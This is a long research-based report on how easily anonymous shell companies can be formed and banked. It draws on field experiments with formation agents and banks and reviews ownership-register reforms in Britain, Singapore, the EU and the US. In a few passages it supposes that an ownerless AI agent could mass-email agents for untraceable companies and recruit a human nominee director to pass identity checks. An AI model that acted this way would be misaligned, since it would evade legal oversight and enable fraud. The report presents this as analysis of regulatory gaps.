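The researchers summarised many of their results in a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for any identification. The count is one divided by the non-compliance rate, so a rate of 5 per cent gives a count of 20. Agents who refuse or don't reply count as failed attempts.

The count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in the rich countries of the international sample. An untraceable company was therefore about three times as hard to get in tax havens, which have the worst reputation for supplying them, as in rich countries. Eight countries that received at least 25 emails, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Jersey and the Seychelles, had no non-compliant offers.

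Findley and colleagues attribute this to the pressure that rich countries have put on tax havens since the late 1990s. The FATF's first blacklist, in 2000, consisted mostly of havens, which had to pass new laws to get off it. Meanwhile, many rich countries left their own formation agents unregulated. Agents in developing countries also checked customers more often than agents in rich countries did, despite being in much poorer places, which weakens the possible excuse that checks cost too much.

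The emails tested only what agents demanded from customers who approached them directly, so even a perfect record like the Seychelles' doesn't guarantee that agents know who owns the companies already on their books. Mossack Fonseca's 2015 audit found that the firm knew the owners of very few of its companies there.

American agents were the least likely to reply and among the most careless when they did. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 2,336 of 2,996 emails to American firms got no answer. Of the 660 replies, 324 were refusals, 62 asked for at least some identification, and 274 offered a company without asking for any. Those 274 were just over 40 per cent of American replies, and about four in five of the replies that offered a company. In the rest of the world, offers without identification made up only 16.5 per cent of all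 replies.

Law firms account for much of the American non-response, and many of them probably have no interest in foreign clients. Only 17 per cent of American law firms replied, compared with 56 per cent of specialist incorporation services. The incorporation services were also less likely than law firms to ask for identification, and by this measure only Kenya was an easier place to get an untraceable company. Agents in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming were among the most willing to supply one.

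### Written rules and actual behaviour

Most countries had formally accepted the rules that these agents were ignoring. The FATF inspects countries and grades them on each of its recommendations. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) tested whether these grades predicted how agents behaved, using 2,161 of the approaches, made to 1,639 agents in 176 countries. The grades for two recommendations on customer checks did not. The grade for the recommendation on beneficial ownership did, but it explained less than 4 per cent of the variation.

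Findley and colleagues got a somewhat better result with a more detailed measure, a database that scores the laws of 61 jurisdictions for each year from 1990 to 2015 on matters such as customer checks, bearer shares and the registration of owners. By 2015 even the lowest-scoring jurisdictions had stricter laws than most of the highest-scoring ones had in 1990. Among jurisdictions with at least ten replies, the 2010 scores explained about 17 per cent of the variation in agents' compliance. The researchers call this relatively strong, though most of the variation remains unexplained. Among the major centres, compliance in the United States fell furthest below what the written rules would suggest, and compliance in Britain was also somewhat lower than its laws implied.

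One of those other things may be enforcement. Allred and colleagues found that agents in tax havens, where regulators had been active, responded when a customer mentioned international law, while agents elsewhere mostly did not. Findley and colleagues report near-perfect records in several countries that regulate their formation agents. Regulation is the most plausible explanation available, but these findings don't prove it, because the researchers could randomise the emails but not the countries.

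### The second round

The team repeated the experiment a decade later with about 5,400 emails and more agents. The table shows the share of emails that led to each result.

| Result | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Some identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

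The shares of emails that got no reply are almost the same, and would be closer still if the first were 61.1 per cent, as the researchers' totals imply. Non-compliance rose slightly. Full compliance changed more, with the share of emails that led to a request for certified documents falling by about two-fifths.

This comparison needs some caution because the two pools of agents differed. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and may have picked up more firms that never deal with foreigners. Some agents had also closed, most famously Mossack Fonseca, and new ones had opened. Having more firms that didn't reply would tend to lower every other row of the table, so it can't explain why offers without identification increased, but a change in the kind of agent might. Findley and colleagues say they can't tell how much the change of pool matters, and conclude only that it is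 hard to argue that the rules had become more effective.

Several countries opened public ownership registers between the two rounds, but those registers did not require agents to request identity documents, which is what the researchers were counting. The emails also predate most of the reforms covered in the next two sections, so an agent who didn't ask for identity documents in 2021 may well have to now.

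### How many emails it takes

At the second round's rate of 10 per cent, the Dodgy Shopping Count is 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten emails. This is an average, so some customers will need to send more. If each email has a one-in-ten chance of producing an offer and the replies are independent, the chance that *n* emails all fail is 0.9 to the power *n*. Ten emails would then produce at least one offer about 65 per cent of the time, and twenty would do so about 88 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take 44 emails.

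Even the first-round figure for tax havens, an average of 25 emails, implies a better than even chance of an offer from twenty.

It is reasonable to assume that agents' replies are independent if the customer picks agents at random from all over the world, but not if he writes only to similar firms. Twenty emails to agents in Jersey might produce nothing, while a customer who wrote mainly to agents in lax places would probably need to send fewer than ten.

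Each extra approach takes a person a few more minutes of writing and reading, while a program could write to 44 formation agents almost as easily as to ten. The count was a fair measure of inconvenience when customers typed their own emails, but making more approaches would hardly slow down an AI agent.

Findley and colleagues received offers by email but bought none of the companies, because signing legal papers in a false name would have been a crime. A much smaller earlier study by Sharman did involve buying companies, so such offers can be real, but nobody knows how many of these agents would have asked for a passport before signing a contract or taking payment. On the other hand, the results could understate how easy it is to buy an untraceable company, because of how the team found its agents. A firm that advertises on Google is easy for regulators to find, so it may well be more careful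 than one that gets its customers by word of mouth.

Hundreds of replies offered a company, with no identification required, to Lennart Andersson, a man who did not exist. Nothing in those replies suggests that the formation agents had checked whether they were dealing with a human being. An ownerless AI agent could presumably get the same offers, but it would then need a way to pay and a name to put on the papers.

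### Asking for a bank account

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) describe the banking experiment in a draft called *Behavioral Institutionalism*. Lying to a bank in writing can be a crime, so this time the customers were real. The researchers set up a dozen shell companies, counting a trust in Pakistan and a Pakistani company that was still not fully formed after two years. The others were in Australia, New Zealand, Britain, Delaware, California, the British Virgin Islands, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which have very different reputations. One of the professors was the beneficial owner. Research assistants wrote to banks under their own names to ask for an account that could send and receive international transfers, without mentioning that this was a study.

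The professors wrote three times to each of about 5,000 banks, including a random sample of branches and every head office listed by SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international payments. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries, firms that sell companies and often help to open accounts for them. They randomly assigned which company each bank heard from and which version of the email it received. In some versions the owner was keen to follow the rules, and in others he refused to reveal his identity. The company's stated revenue was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, all of which matched research funding that the professors had actually handled.

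Banks answered 22.7 per cent of the emails. As with the formation agents, caution probably doesn't explain most of the silence, because about three-quarters of the banks had already ignored a harmless enquiry sent as a test. The researchers phoned 95 of these and couldn't reach most of them on the numbers listed on their websites.

The banks that replied distinguished surprisingly little between customers. Refusals clearly increased when the customer had a link with Pakistan, which the researchers had chosen to signal a risk of terrorist financing, or when the owner insisted on secrecy. Banks seemed to turn these customers away, but not to ask the rest for more proof as the risk rose. They were less likely to ask for the owner's identification if the company was from the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles than if it was from Australia or New Zealand. Revenue made no significant difference,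 even between $500,000 and $30 million. The intermediaries were less sensitive to risk than the banks.

The team had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict these results, and the scholars expected much larger effects. The researchers described banks as "remarkably insensitive to risk" in their 2021 draft, but the abstract that Findley, Nielson and Sharman later filed with the replication data for the published paper describes them as "moderately responsive", though with small effects.

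In a summary of the published paper, *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest that banks follow "organizational scripts". An employee working through a standard checklist would treat a $30 million customer the same as a $500,000 one, while a bank that only weighed risk against profit should have treated them differently. A more mundane explanation fits nearly as well. Whoever answers a bank's general enquiries may send everyone the same list of documents, and the compliance department may consider risk only when an application arrives. The team planned to open some accounts eventually, but these results cover only replies to emails, so they can't show how many of the companies would have got through the full process.

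About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's, which is the most useful finding for anyone with a nominee. The research assistants represented the companies but did not own them, so a request for "your passport" might have meant the assistant's. The team wrote back to clarify, and classed the reply as non-compliant if the bank or intermediary still didn't ask for the owner's identification.

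Karim, the nominee manager of Plover Lane LLC, could honestly satisfy such a request with his own passport, and the bank would still not know that Elena exists. American banks have specific rules about this, which this report covers later.

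## Do ownership registers reveal who controls a company?

Governments set up ownership registers to defeat arrangements like the one behind Plover Lane LLC. Elena would have to put her name on an official list of beneficial owners, and anyone allowed to read the list could find her. How well this works depends on what officials do with the names companies send them. They can record a name as it arrives, check that the person exists, usually by matching a face to a passport, or check that the person really controls the company, which means finding out who gives the orders and who gets the money.

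If Plover Lane names an invented man as its owner, a register that only records names will list him, but a passport check should keep him off it. If the company names Ruth instead, she can produce a genuine passport, and only a check on who controls the company would lead to Elena. Britain has spent the past decade moving from recording names to checking passports. Checking control is much harder, and neither Britain nor Singapore does it for every company.

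### Britain's public register

Since 2016, British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" on a public register. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that someone can qualify by holding more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, having the power to appoint or remove directors, or influencing key decisions without formally owning anything.

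For years, Companies House only recorded what companies told it. In its first assessment of how criminals abuse the register, Companies House (2024) admitted it had been a "passive acceptor" of documents. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) mentions directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, and Colliander's *Kalle Anka i styrelsen* (2026) mentions another called Donald Duck.

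Other false entries did more harm. Companies House found dead people listed as directors, some appointed after their deaths. Somebody used employees' details stolen in two data breaches to form 1,020 companies without the employees' knowledge. Company accounts were also unreliable. *Posts tagged "Companies House"*, a list of investigations by the British research group Tax Policy Associates, includes a company that claimed assets of £100 trillion.

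### What Britain checks now

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made Companies House responsible for the accuracy of the register. Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (2024), a plan for putting the law into effect, calls the changes the biggest since company registration began in 1844. Since March 2024 officials have been able to query suspicious filings and remove false ones.

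Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. A director or owner proves her identity online, or through an authorised agent such as an accountant, and receives a personal code. She then uses it to link herself to each of her companies. A new director has to do this before taking up the post, and a new owner within 14 days. Most existing directors had until their company's next annual confirmation statement to comply, during a transition period that ended on 17 November 2026.

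*Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (Companies House, 2026) reports that around 90 per cent of live companies had complied by the end of that period, and that Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is one person's role at one company, so someone with five directorships counts five times. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) gives a more exact compliance figure of 88.1 per cent for 11 November, with another 11.4 per cent "on a route towards compliance or enforcement". The 11.4 per cent includes both companies that are about to comply and companies that may never comply.

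Companies House has not yet extended the checks to limited partnerships, to companies that serve as directors of other companies, or to the officers of companies listed as controlling owners. It doesn't yet check the people who submit the forms either, and won't start before November 2027, according to *Companies House reform*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Even complete coverage would not reveal Elena. According to Companies House's *Equality impact assessment for identity verification* (2026), the objective of verification is to ensure that a person "is who they say they are". Karim and Ruth both use their real identities, so both would pass. If Plover Lane were a British company, it would commit an offence by naming Ruth as its controller instead of Elena, but the identity check would not detect this.

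### Did the checks remove invented directors?

Most of the official figures count completed paperwork. Shareflo, which sells software for managing shares and company filings, tried to measure an effect on fraud in *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*. It relied on the rule that a company cannot file its annual confirmation statement until every director has verified their identity, so a company with an invented director should be unable to file it.

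Shareflo examined about three million active private companies on 1 September 2026. Colliander reports that 56,710 of them were between one and twelve months late with a filing, roughly 33,000 (139 per cent) more than a year earlier. Shareflo removed companies that had been similarly late the year before and those with no human director, leaving 52,397. By 19 September, 13,401 of these had dealt with the overdue filing. In another 5,321, every director had verified their identity for another company, so they could evidently prove who they were. The remaining 33,675 had at least one director for whom Shareflo found no sign of verification.

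The timing fits the explanation that some of these directors don't exist. Delays of less than a month increased only modestly, and the number of companies more than a year late hardly changed, so the increase was mainly among companies between a month and a year late, where the new rule should have had its effect. But a real director might also ignore the letters, fall out with his colleagues, or abandon a failed business without closing it. Shareflo notes that the late companies are concentrated in trades such as construction and catering, where fraud is common, but these trades also have many small firms with nobody to do the paperwork. Shareflo accepts that it hasn't shown any particular company to be fraudulent, so the 33,675 are better treated as companies worth investigating than as a count of frauds.

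According to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), it accepted 18,500 changes of director in the week before the checks became compulsory, 68 per cent more than in the same period of 2024. From the start of compulsory checks to the end of March 2026, companies made 139,000 applications to be struck off, an increase of 24 per cent. Some people may have been removing invented directors or abandoning companies they could no longer use, but honest owners could have produced the same figures by updating their records to remove directors who had retired.

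Shareflo's founder, Richard Thornton, also warned that identity documents are getting easier to forge. A good enough forgery would let a company with an invented director file on time, and Shareflo's method would miss it. The method would also miss every company whose stand-in is a real person with a genuine passport.

### From invented directors to recruited ones

Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted before identity checks began that fraudsters would respond by paying real people, whom it calls "muppets", to lend their names. It argues that most fraudulent British companies had used entirely fictional directors because they were easier and cheaper.

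Its main example is Donna, who appeared to be advertising easy money to her friends on Facebook. One post offered £450 a time, up to four times. Donna had been an officer of 23 businesses. Typically she became a director, resigned within a few months and was replaced by someone living in the Philippines, after which the company closed. Another woman, Kelly, replied to the post asking for details and was soon a director of several companies.

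Their companies were part of a "mini umbrella" fraud, in which organisers create thousands of tiny companies to claim tax reliefs meant for real small businesses. The British tax authority had responded to earlier versions by limiting the relief to companies with UK directors. The organisers then hired people like Donna to satisfy the rule, and replaced them with cheaper directors abroad once the claims had started. This is the best evidence for the prediction, because one group of fraudsters recruited real people when a rule made them necessary.

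It is less clear whether the same thing has happened since November 2025. Recruited directors were common before then. In 2024 Companies House described "company mules", who accept money for the use of their details, and gangs that gave people holidays in Britain in return for becoming "stooge" directors. Some foreign students sold their details before going home. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets* describes an IT worker in the Seychelles who received $250 a month for signing papers for British firms he did not run. IBTimes UK's *£2.2bn Tax Dodge Scandal* summarises a BBC undercover investigation into "ghost directors" who fronted more than 100 shops, often for £250 to £300 a month. That investigation came out about two weeks before the checks became compulsory, so it can't show a response to them.

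Companies have continued to recruit nominees. ResumeGeni's *Non-Operational Director* (2026), a job advertisement from February, offered a permanent UK resident £25 a month to act as a nominee, sign papers and support compliance while the company set up a bank account. The advertiser may have had a lawful reason, and one advertisement is not evidence of a trend. In June 2026 Companies House still listed "front directors" among the common abuses of the register, but it did not say how many there were or whether the number had risen.

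The evidence since the checks began suggests they have made invented directors harder to use, but nobody has published a count of recruited directors from before and after. The personal codes should eventually make recruited directors easier to count. Solicitors Journal's *Companies House and the architecture of financial crime* points out that a person could previously appear to be several people by leaving out a middle name or changing a date of birth. With one code per person, somebody like Donna should show up as the director of 23 companies. An organiser could avoid this by using each recruit only a few times, and the Facebook post already set a limit of four.

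Tax Policy Associates proposed that new directors should have to type out a warning about acting for someone else, and that prosecutors should publicise cases against people like Donna. Publicity might deter some recruits, but it seems harsh on others, since Companies House had found fraudsters paying people with learning difficulties who could not understand what a director does.

Prosecutors have started with easier cases. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first convictions over identity checks in September. Two directors had kept acting without verifying their identities, and a third had verified his own but let an unverified colleague keep acting. A court fined them between £80 and £307, plus costs. All three were real people who had verified their identities by the time of the hearing, and nobody suggested that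 they were fronting for anyone.

Recruits abroad are cheap to use and have even less to fear. Tax Policy Associates (2025) argues that a foreign director can ignore a British fine and in practice won't be prosecuted. The group counted 900,000 British companies with no UK director and found them 17 times more likely to show signs of fraud than other companies, though living abroad doesn't make a director dishonest.

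An ownerless AI agent would face the same obstacle as the fraudsters. Unless it had convincing forged documents, it would need to recruit a human director. If that person also held the shares, a register entry naming them as the owner might well be accurate.

### Finding the real controller

The British authorities sometimes find out who is behind a company, but mostly through investigations rather than the register's routine checks. On 29 January 2026 the High Court closed three connected formation agents that had helped to register more than 11,000 British companies, mainly for clients in China. The Insolvency Service's *UK business factory linked to registration of thousands of companies* says the agents had done no background checks on these clients. More than 8,500 companies had used one address in South Croydon, where uncollected post had piled up to the letterbox.

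In June the court closed two more agents, which had registered over 4,300 companies. Sovereign Group's *UK Insolvency Service continues crackdown on firms exploiting Companies House register* reports that one man had controlled both until November 2024, although the register did not list him as their controller. He denied knowing anything about the agents, but investigators found that he held the lease on an address the business used and had signed a rental agreement with one of them.

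Checking who controls a company takes a lot of work. Britain has about 5.5 million companies. In the year to March 2026, Companies House passed 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which opened 19 investigations as a result.

Addresses are much easier to check, and the authorities have removed companies in bulk over them. A joint operation led to the removal of 11,500 companies in the year to July 2025 for breaking the rules on registered offices. According to the National Crime Agency, officers visited eleven addresses used by 30 high-risk formation agents during the operation. One company had registered between 4,000 and 5,000 businesses at a London address, though the businesses were based elsewhere. By March 2026 Companies House had removed 151,000 registered addresses, and it strikes off companies that don't replace them. This probably hinders people who mass-produce shell companies,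 but it doesn't affect companies that have a valid address and a false owner.

Since 2022, foreign companies that own British land have had to name their beneficial owners on a separate register, and a regulated agent in Britain has to verify the information, which in principle goes further than a passport check. Tax Policy Associates (2024) identified eleven connected companies whose declared owners appeared to be false, although the same agent had verified ten of them. These are the group's allegations, not court findings, but they illustrate the problem with asking a paid intermediary to confirm what its client says. Mossack Fonseca relied on banks and law firms in much the same way.

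### The international standard

Countries' rules on company ownership largely follow Recommendation 24 of the FATF, which tightened it in March 2022. Before then, a country could rely on companies or banks to hold ownership information and produce it when the police asked. Under the revised standard, a public body must hold the information in a register, unless the country has another system that gives authorities equally efficient access. Companies must still keep it too.

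The FATF wants beneficial ownership information to be adequate, accurate and up to date. "Adequate" means enough to identify the owner and explain how they exercise control. "Accurate" means that someone has verified the owner's "identity and status" using reliable, independent sources. "Status" means being the beneficial owner, so the standard covers checks on control as well as identity. "Up to date" means that changes reach the records within a reasonable period, such as a month. But countries may vary the amount of checking according to risk, which leaves room for a system that mostly checks identity.

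The revision also tightened the rules on nominees, who must now tell both the company and the register whom they act for if their country chooses disclosure. The British form for appointing a director has no box for this, so Britain relies on the company to name the person behind the nominee as a controlling owner.

The FATF's last assessment of Britain, in 2018, criticised the lack of verified information on the register, according to Spotlight on Corruption. Identity checks address much of that criticism, but they do little to establish whether a person listed as an owner really is one. The FATF will next assess Britain in 2027.

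### Singapore's rules for nominees

Singapore's resident-director rule creates a steady demand for nominee directors, and the country has regulated them directly. A 2023 money-laundering case involving about S$3 billion drew attention to the business of providing nominees, and new laws took effect on 9 June 2025.

Anyone who acts as a nominee director as a business must now be appointed through a registered formation agent, which must satisfy itself that the person is "fit and proper". An agent that breaks its anti-money-laundering duties can be fined up to S$100,000. Companies must also tell the state which of their directors and shareholders are nominees and who appointed them. The public can see which directors are nominees, but only public agencies can see who appointed them.

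These rules would have hindered GT Group, the agent that made Lu Zhang a director. Someone would have had to judge her fit to direct her companies and be accountable for that judgement. A bank or supplier that looked up one of the companies would also have known to ask whom she represented.

The system still largely depends on nominees telling the truth. A director who acts as a nominee as a favour to a friend isn't doing it as a business, so no agent vets him. He should still declare the friend, but if he doesn't, he looks like any other director. The state records whom a nominee claims to represent, and investigators have to discover any lie. It is too early to know how many people have stopped using nominees and how many have only stopped declaring them.

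### Privacy and the European Union

The EU once required more public access to ownership registers than Singapore. A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. On 22 November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. In one of the two cases, the challenge rested on the claim that publication would expose an owner and his family to kidnapping, blackmail and violence.

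The court accepted that fighting money laundering is important enough to justify a serious intrusion into private life, but it objected that the directive gave the general public access. An unlimited number of people could learn about an owner's finances for reasons unrelated to crime, then copy the information and pass it on, leaving the owner with little defence. Public authorities and banks, which had the main responsibility for preventing money laundering, already had access. The court thought that journalists and campaign groups working on the subject also had a legitimate interest in seeing the registers. EU lawmakers had complained that "legitimate interest" was hard to define, but the court held that this could not justify opening the registers to everyone.

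Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, soon closed their registers to the public. In 2024 the EU adopted new rules, most of which apply from 10 July 2027. They give access to people with a legitimate interest, and presume that journalists, civil society groups and academics working on financial crime have one. Nominees will have to tell the company whom they act for, and the company will have to tell the register. The bodies that run the registers will have to verify the information they receive, and will have powers to inspect a company's premises. As written, the rules come closer to checking who controls a company than anything Companies House does routinely, but how well they work will depend on how many inspectors governments pay for.

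The usual reply to the court is that outsiders find things officials miss. Tax Policy Associates found the £100 trillion company by running an automated search of the register, and Shareflo needed the records of three million companies. A journalist who has to request records one company at a time can follow up a suspicion but can't easily search for patterns like these.

When a register releases information only on application, very few people may see it. The British register of foreign landowners keeps most information about trusts unpublished, but people have been able to apply to see it since August 2025. By the end of March 2026, Companies House had received 27 applications and approved eight. The low number may reflect little interest or a process that puts people off.

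Britain has kept its register public and tried to limit the harm by letting people hide some details, including their day of birth and, in most cases, their home address. But in March 2026 Tax Policy Associates reported that a flaw in the Companies House website had let outsiders open any registered company's private dashboard for five months. The flaw exposed directors' home and email addresses, and would have let an attacker change a company's details. It is a serious objection to collecting the information, but not to publishing owners' names, because a closed register with the same flaw would have leaked the same addresses.

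### What registers cost

The other common objection is that honest businesses pay for a system that criminals evade. Companies House covers the running costs by charging higher fees. The online identity check is free, and 90 per cent of people who had completed it told a Companies House survey that it was easy, though the question left out anyone who had given up. Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that Companies House sent 983,000 letters between November 2025 and May 2026 to companies that had not met the requirements, though many of these companies were probably just late.

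Companies House cites an estimate that verifying every identity on the register would make its information worth £210 million to £400 million more a year. That is about £38 to £73 per company, so an accountant's fee for verifying two directors could cancel out the first year's benefit, although the check does not have to be repeated every year. The estimate covers only the value of greater transparency, not any benefit from reduced fraud. Nobody has yet measured how much verification reduces fraud, and the reduction will be smaller if fraudsters can hire a real director for £25 a month instead of inventing one.

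## What is left of the US Corporate Transparency Act?

The United States opened a federal ownership register in January 2024, and less than fifteen months later it stopped requiring American companies to report to it. Congress has not repealed the law behind the register, the Corporate Transparency Act, and a federal appeals court has found it constitutional. But the Treasury has used a power in the Act to exempt nearly every company the Act covered.

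### What the Act required

The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, after Congress overrode President Trump's veto. It applied to corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a US state or Indian tribe, and to foreign companies registered to do business in a state or tribal jurisdiction. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the register, published the detailed rules in September 2022. Companies formed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to report, those formed during 2024 had 90 days, and later ones had 30 days.

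Twenty-three kinds of company were exempt. Bilzin Sumberg's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Implementing CTA* (2022) lists banks, insurers and listed companies among them, along with any "large operating company", meaning one with more than 20 full-time US employees, more than $5 million in sales and a physical office in the country. A shell company could hardly meet that description, but an old shelf company could sometimes use an exemption for companies that had existed since the start of 2020 and had no business or assets. A recent change of ownership ended that exemption, so once the formation agent sold the company, the buyer had 30 days to report.

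According to FinCEN's *CTA BOI Reporting Final Rule Supporting Statement* (2022), a beneficial owner was an individual who either owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it, directly or indirectly. Under FinCEN's rules, senior officers had substantial control, as did anyone who could appoint or remove them or who had substantial influence over important decisions. The Act excluded nominees acting for another individual from the definition, so that companies would have to name the person behind the nominee.

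Plover Lane LLC would therefore have had to report Elena, who meets both tests. It would not have had to report Ruth, because she is a nominee. It might not have had to report Karim either, though a cautious lawyer would probably have listed him because he is the manager.

For each owner, the company had to give a name, date of birth and address, along with the number and an image of a passport or similar document. A company formed in 2024 or later also had to name its "company applicant", the individual who filed the formation papers, plus anyone else who directed the filing. The applicant was often an employee of the formation agent.

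Anyone who wilfully failed to report, or reported something false, faced a civil penalty of up to $500 a day (before adjustment for inflation), a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

The register was closed to the public. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence and law enforcement purposes. State and local police needed court authorisation, foreign authorities had to go through a federal agency, and a bank could look up a customer only with the customer's consent. The register contained whatever companies had certified about themselves. FinCEN collected images of passports, but the Act didn't require it to match a face to them, a check that Companies House now makes.

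### The challenges in court

Small-business groups made two main arguments against the Act. The first was that it exceeded Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, because a company does not engage in commerce merely by existing under state law. The second was that compulsory reporting was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

A district court in Alabama accepted the commerce argument in 2024, but its order protected only the groups that had sued. The most disruptive order came on 3 December 2024, less than a month before the main filing deadline, when a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide in a case brought by a company called Texas Top Cop Shop. A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule on 7 January 2025. The Supreme Court lifted the first order on 23 January, but the second kept reporting on hold until 18 February. FinCEN then gave most companies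 until 21 March to file.

Those orders settled only whether companies had to file while the cases continued. The Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled on the Act itself on 16 December 2025. It rejected the Fourth Amendment argument. It also held that the Act "facially regulates economic activity", as Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) reported. Texas Top Cop Shop (2026) and its fellow challengers objected in a petition to the Supreme Court that this reasoning lets Congress regulate corporations merely because they exist.

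According to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act appeal ordered held in abeyance pending new US rule* (2025), the Fifth Circuit put the government's appeal against the first Texas order on hold until the Treasury issued its final rule, although it found that the interim rule had not made the case entirely moot. Twenty-five states urged the Supreme Court to step in anyway. Leddy (2026), in *Corporate Transparency Act challenges still pending as SCOTUS term wraps up*, quotes their warning that the whole Act "could spring back to life" under a new administration or after one adverse ruling.

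The government opposed review of the Eleventh Circuit's decision, arguing in its brief that the new rule might leave the small-business group with nothing to complain about (MLex, *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot*). On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case (MLex, *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*, 2026). The refusal sets no precedent, so the Eleventh Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its three states. In June, another challenge, in the Fourth Circuit, was still waiting for the final rule.

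### From 32.6 million companies to 28,000

On 2 March 2025, before any appeals court had ruled on the Act, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce it against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule on 26 March removed domestic companies from the definition of a "reporting company" and exempted foreign companies from having to name their American owners.

The final rule made this permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced it on 11 August in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), and it took effect on 14 August. The final rule also went slightly further than the interim rule. A foreign company no longer has to name the American lawyer or formation agent who registered it, and Americans who had obtained a personal FinCEN number no longer have to keep their details up to date. Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S.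 Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting* puts the number of these Americans at about 760,000.

FinCEN originally estimated that at least 32.6 million companies would have to report, according to Lathrop GPM's *Beneficial Owner Information Reporting*. It now estimates about 28,000, fewer than one in a thousand of the original number. Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, cite about 20,000 for the interim rule. That number comes from FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), where it covers only the foreign companies that had not yet filed.

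According to Aschettino's account of the final rule, roughly 13,000 of the 28,000 companies that must still report had filed by the end of 2025, although the deadline for companies already registered had passed in April. If FinCEN's estimate is right, the register is missing more than half of the few companies it still covers.

The exemption depends on where the company was formed. Plover Lane is a Wyoming LLC, so it reports nothing, even if Elena lives in Moscow. If she had formed it in the British Virgin Islands and registered it in Wyoming, it would have to report her as its owner. If she were American, that foreign company would still have to file, but the form would name no owner.

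### The Treasury's reasons

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies only if he finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to the police and intelligence agencies. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, made both findings for every company formed in the United States, and FinCEN records that the other two agreed.

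His main reason was cost. FinCEN had estimated that first reports would cost businesses $21.7 billion in the first year, and it expected the exemption to save an average of about $9 billion a year, or about $276 for each of 32.6 million companies. But for the simplest companies, FinCEN estimated that a first report would take 90 minutes, mostly to read the form and gather information, and cost $82. The Treasury also reasoned that most small firms are honest, and that banks have a separate duty to identify the owners of companies that open accounts.

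The estimate of the benefits is much less developed. FinCEN conceded that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to value the information it would lose. The Treasury's own risk assessment in 2022 had called the lack of timely ownership information a key weakness in American defences against money laundering. FinCEN's finding that domestic reports would not be "highly useful" needed more evidence than it offered, though this does not prove that the register was worth $9 billion a year. The register had little chance to show results, because it had existed for little over a year and its main deadline had been repeatedly suspended.

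The Treasury's case for keeping foreign companies under the reporting rule is also weaker than it looks. It relied on a finding by the FATF and Egmont Group that most of the shell company cases they studied included a corporation in a foreign jurisdiction. But an investigator in London would presumably count a Wyoming LLC as foreign. Culture Box and the other two LLCs that the FBI linked to North Korea were Wyoming companies, and would be exempt under the new rule.

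Commenters on the interim rule had pointed out that foreigners could easily avoid it. Aschettino describes the concern that a foreign owner could form a domestic LLC. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* notes that an established foreign company could similarly form a US subsidiary and move its American operations into it. Of the 118 comment letters, 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 were neutral.

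Supporters of the original Act reacted angrily to the final rule. Scott Greytak of Transparency International U.S. said that it would hamper investigations of drug cartels' finances while the administration was claiming to put maximum pressure on the cartels. The FACT Coalition, which campaigns for financial transparency, warned that the rule could bring censure from the FATF, which is evaluating the United States. Leddy (2026), in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, also quotes the Treasury's response to the charge that it had defied Congress. The Treasury argued that the Act calls for a "balancing test" between useful information and the burden on business, and that the new rule strikes that balance differently.

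That is a fair reading of parts of the Act, which tells the Treasury to minimise burdens. But Congress seems unlikely to have meant the Treasury to use its power to make exceptions to exempt 99.9 per cent of the companies covered.

### The planned deletion and the states' lawsuit

FinCEN also intends to delete much of what it has already collected. It plans to search the database once, using documents such as US passports and driving licences to identify Americans. People don't have to ask for deletion, and FinCEN will post a notice when it has finished. Any information about Americans that companies file after 10 February 2027 will stay in the database.

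It is less clear what will happen to information about foreigners who own American companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury announced only the deletion of information about US persons. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes a broader deletion of anything the final rule would not have required, including information associated with domestic companies. On that reading, Elena's entry would be deleted even if she had filed a Russian passport.

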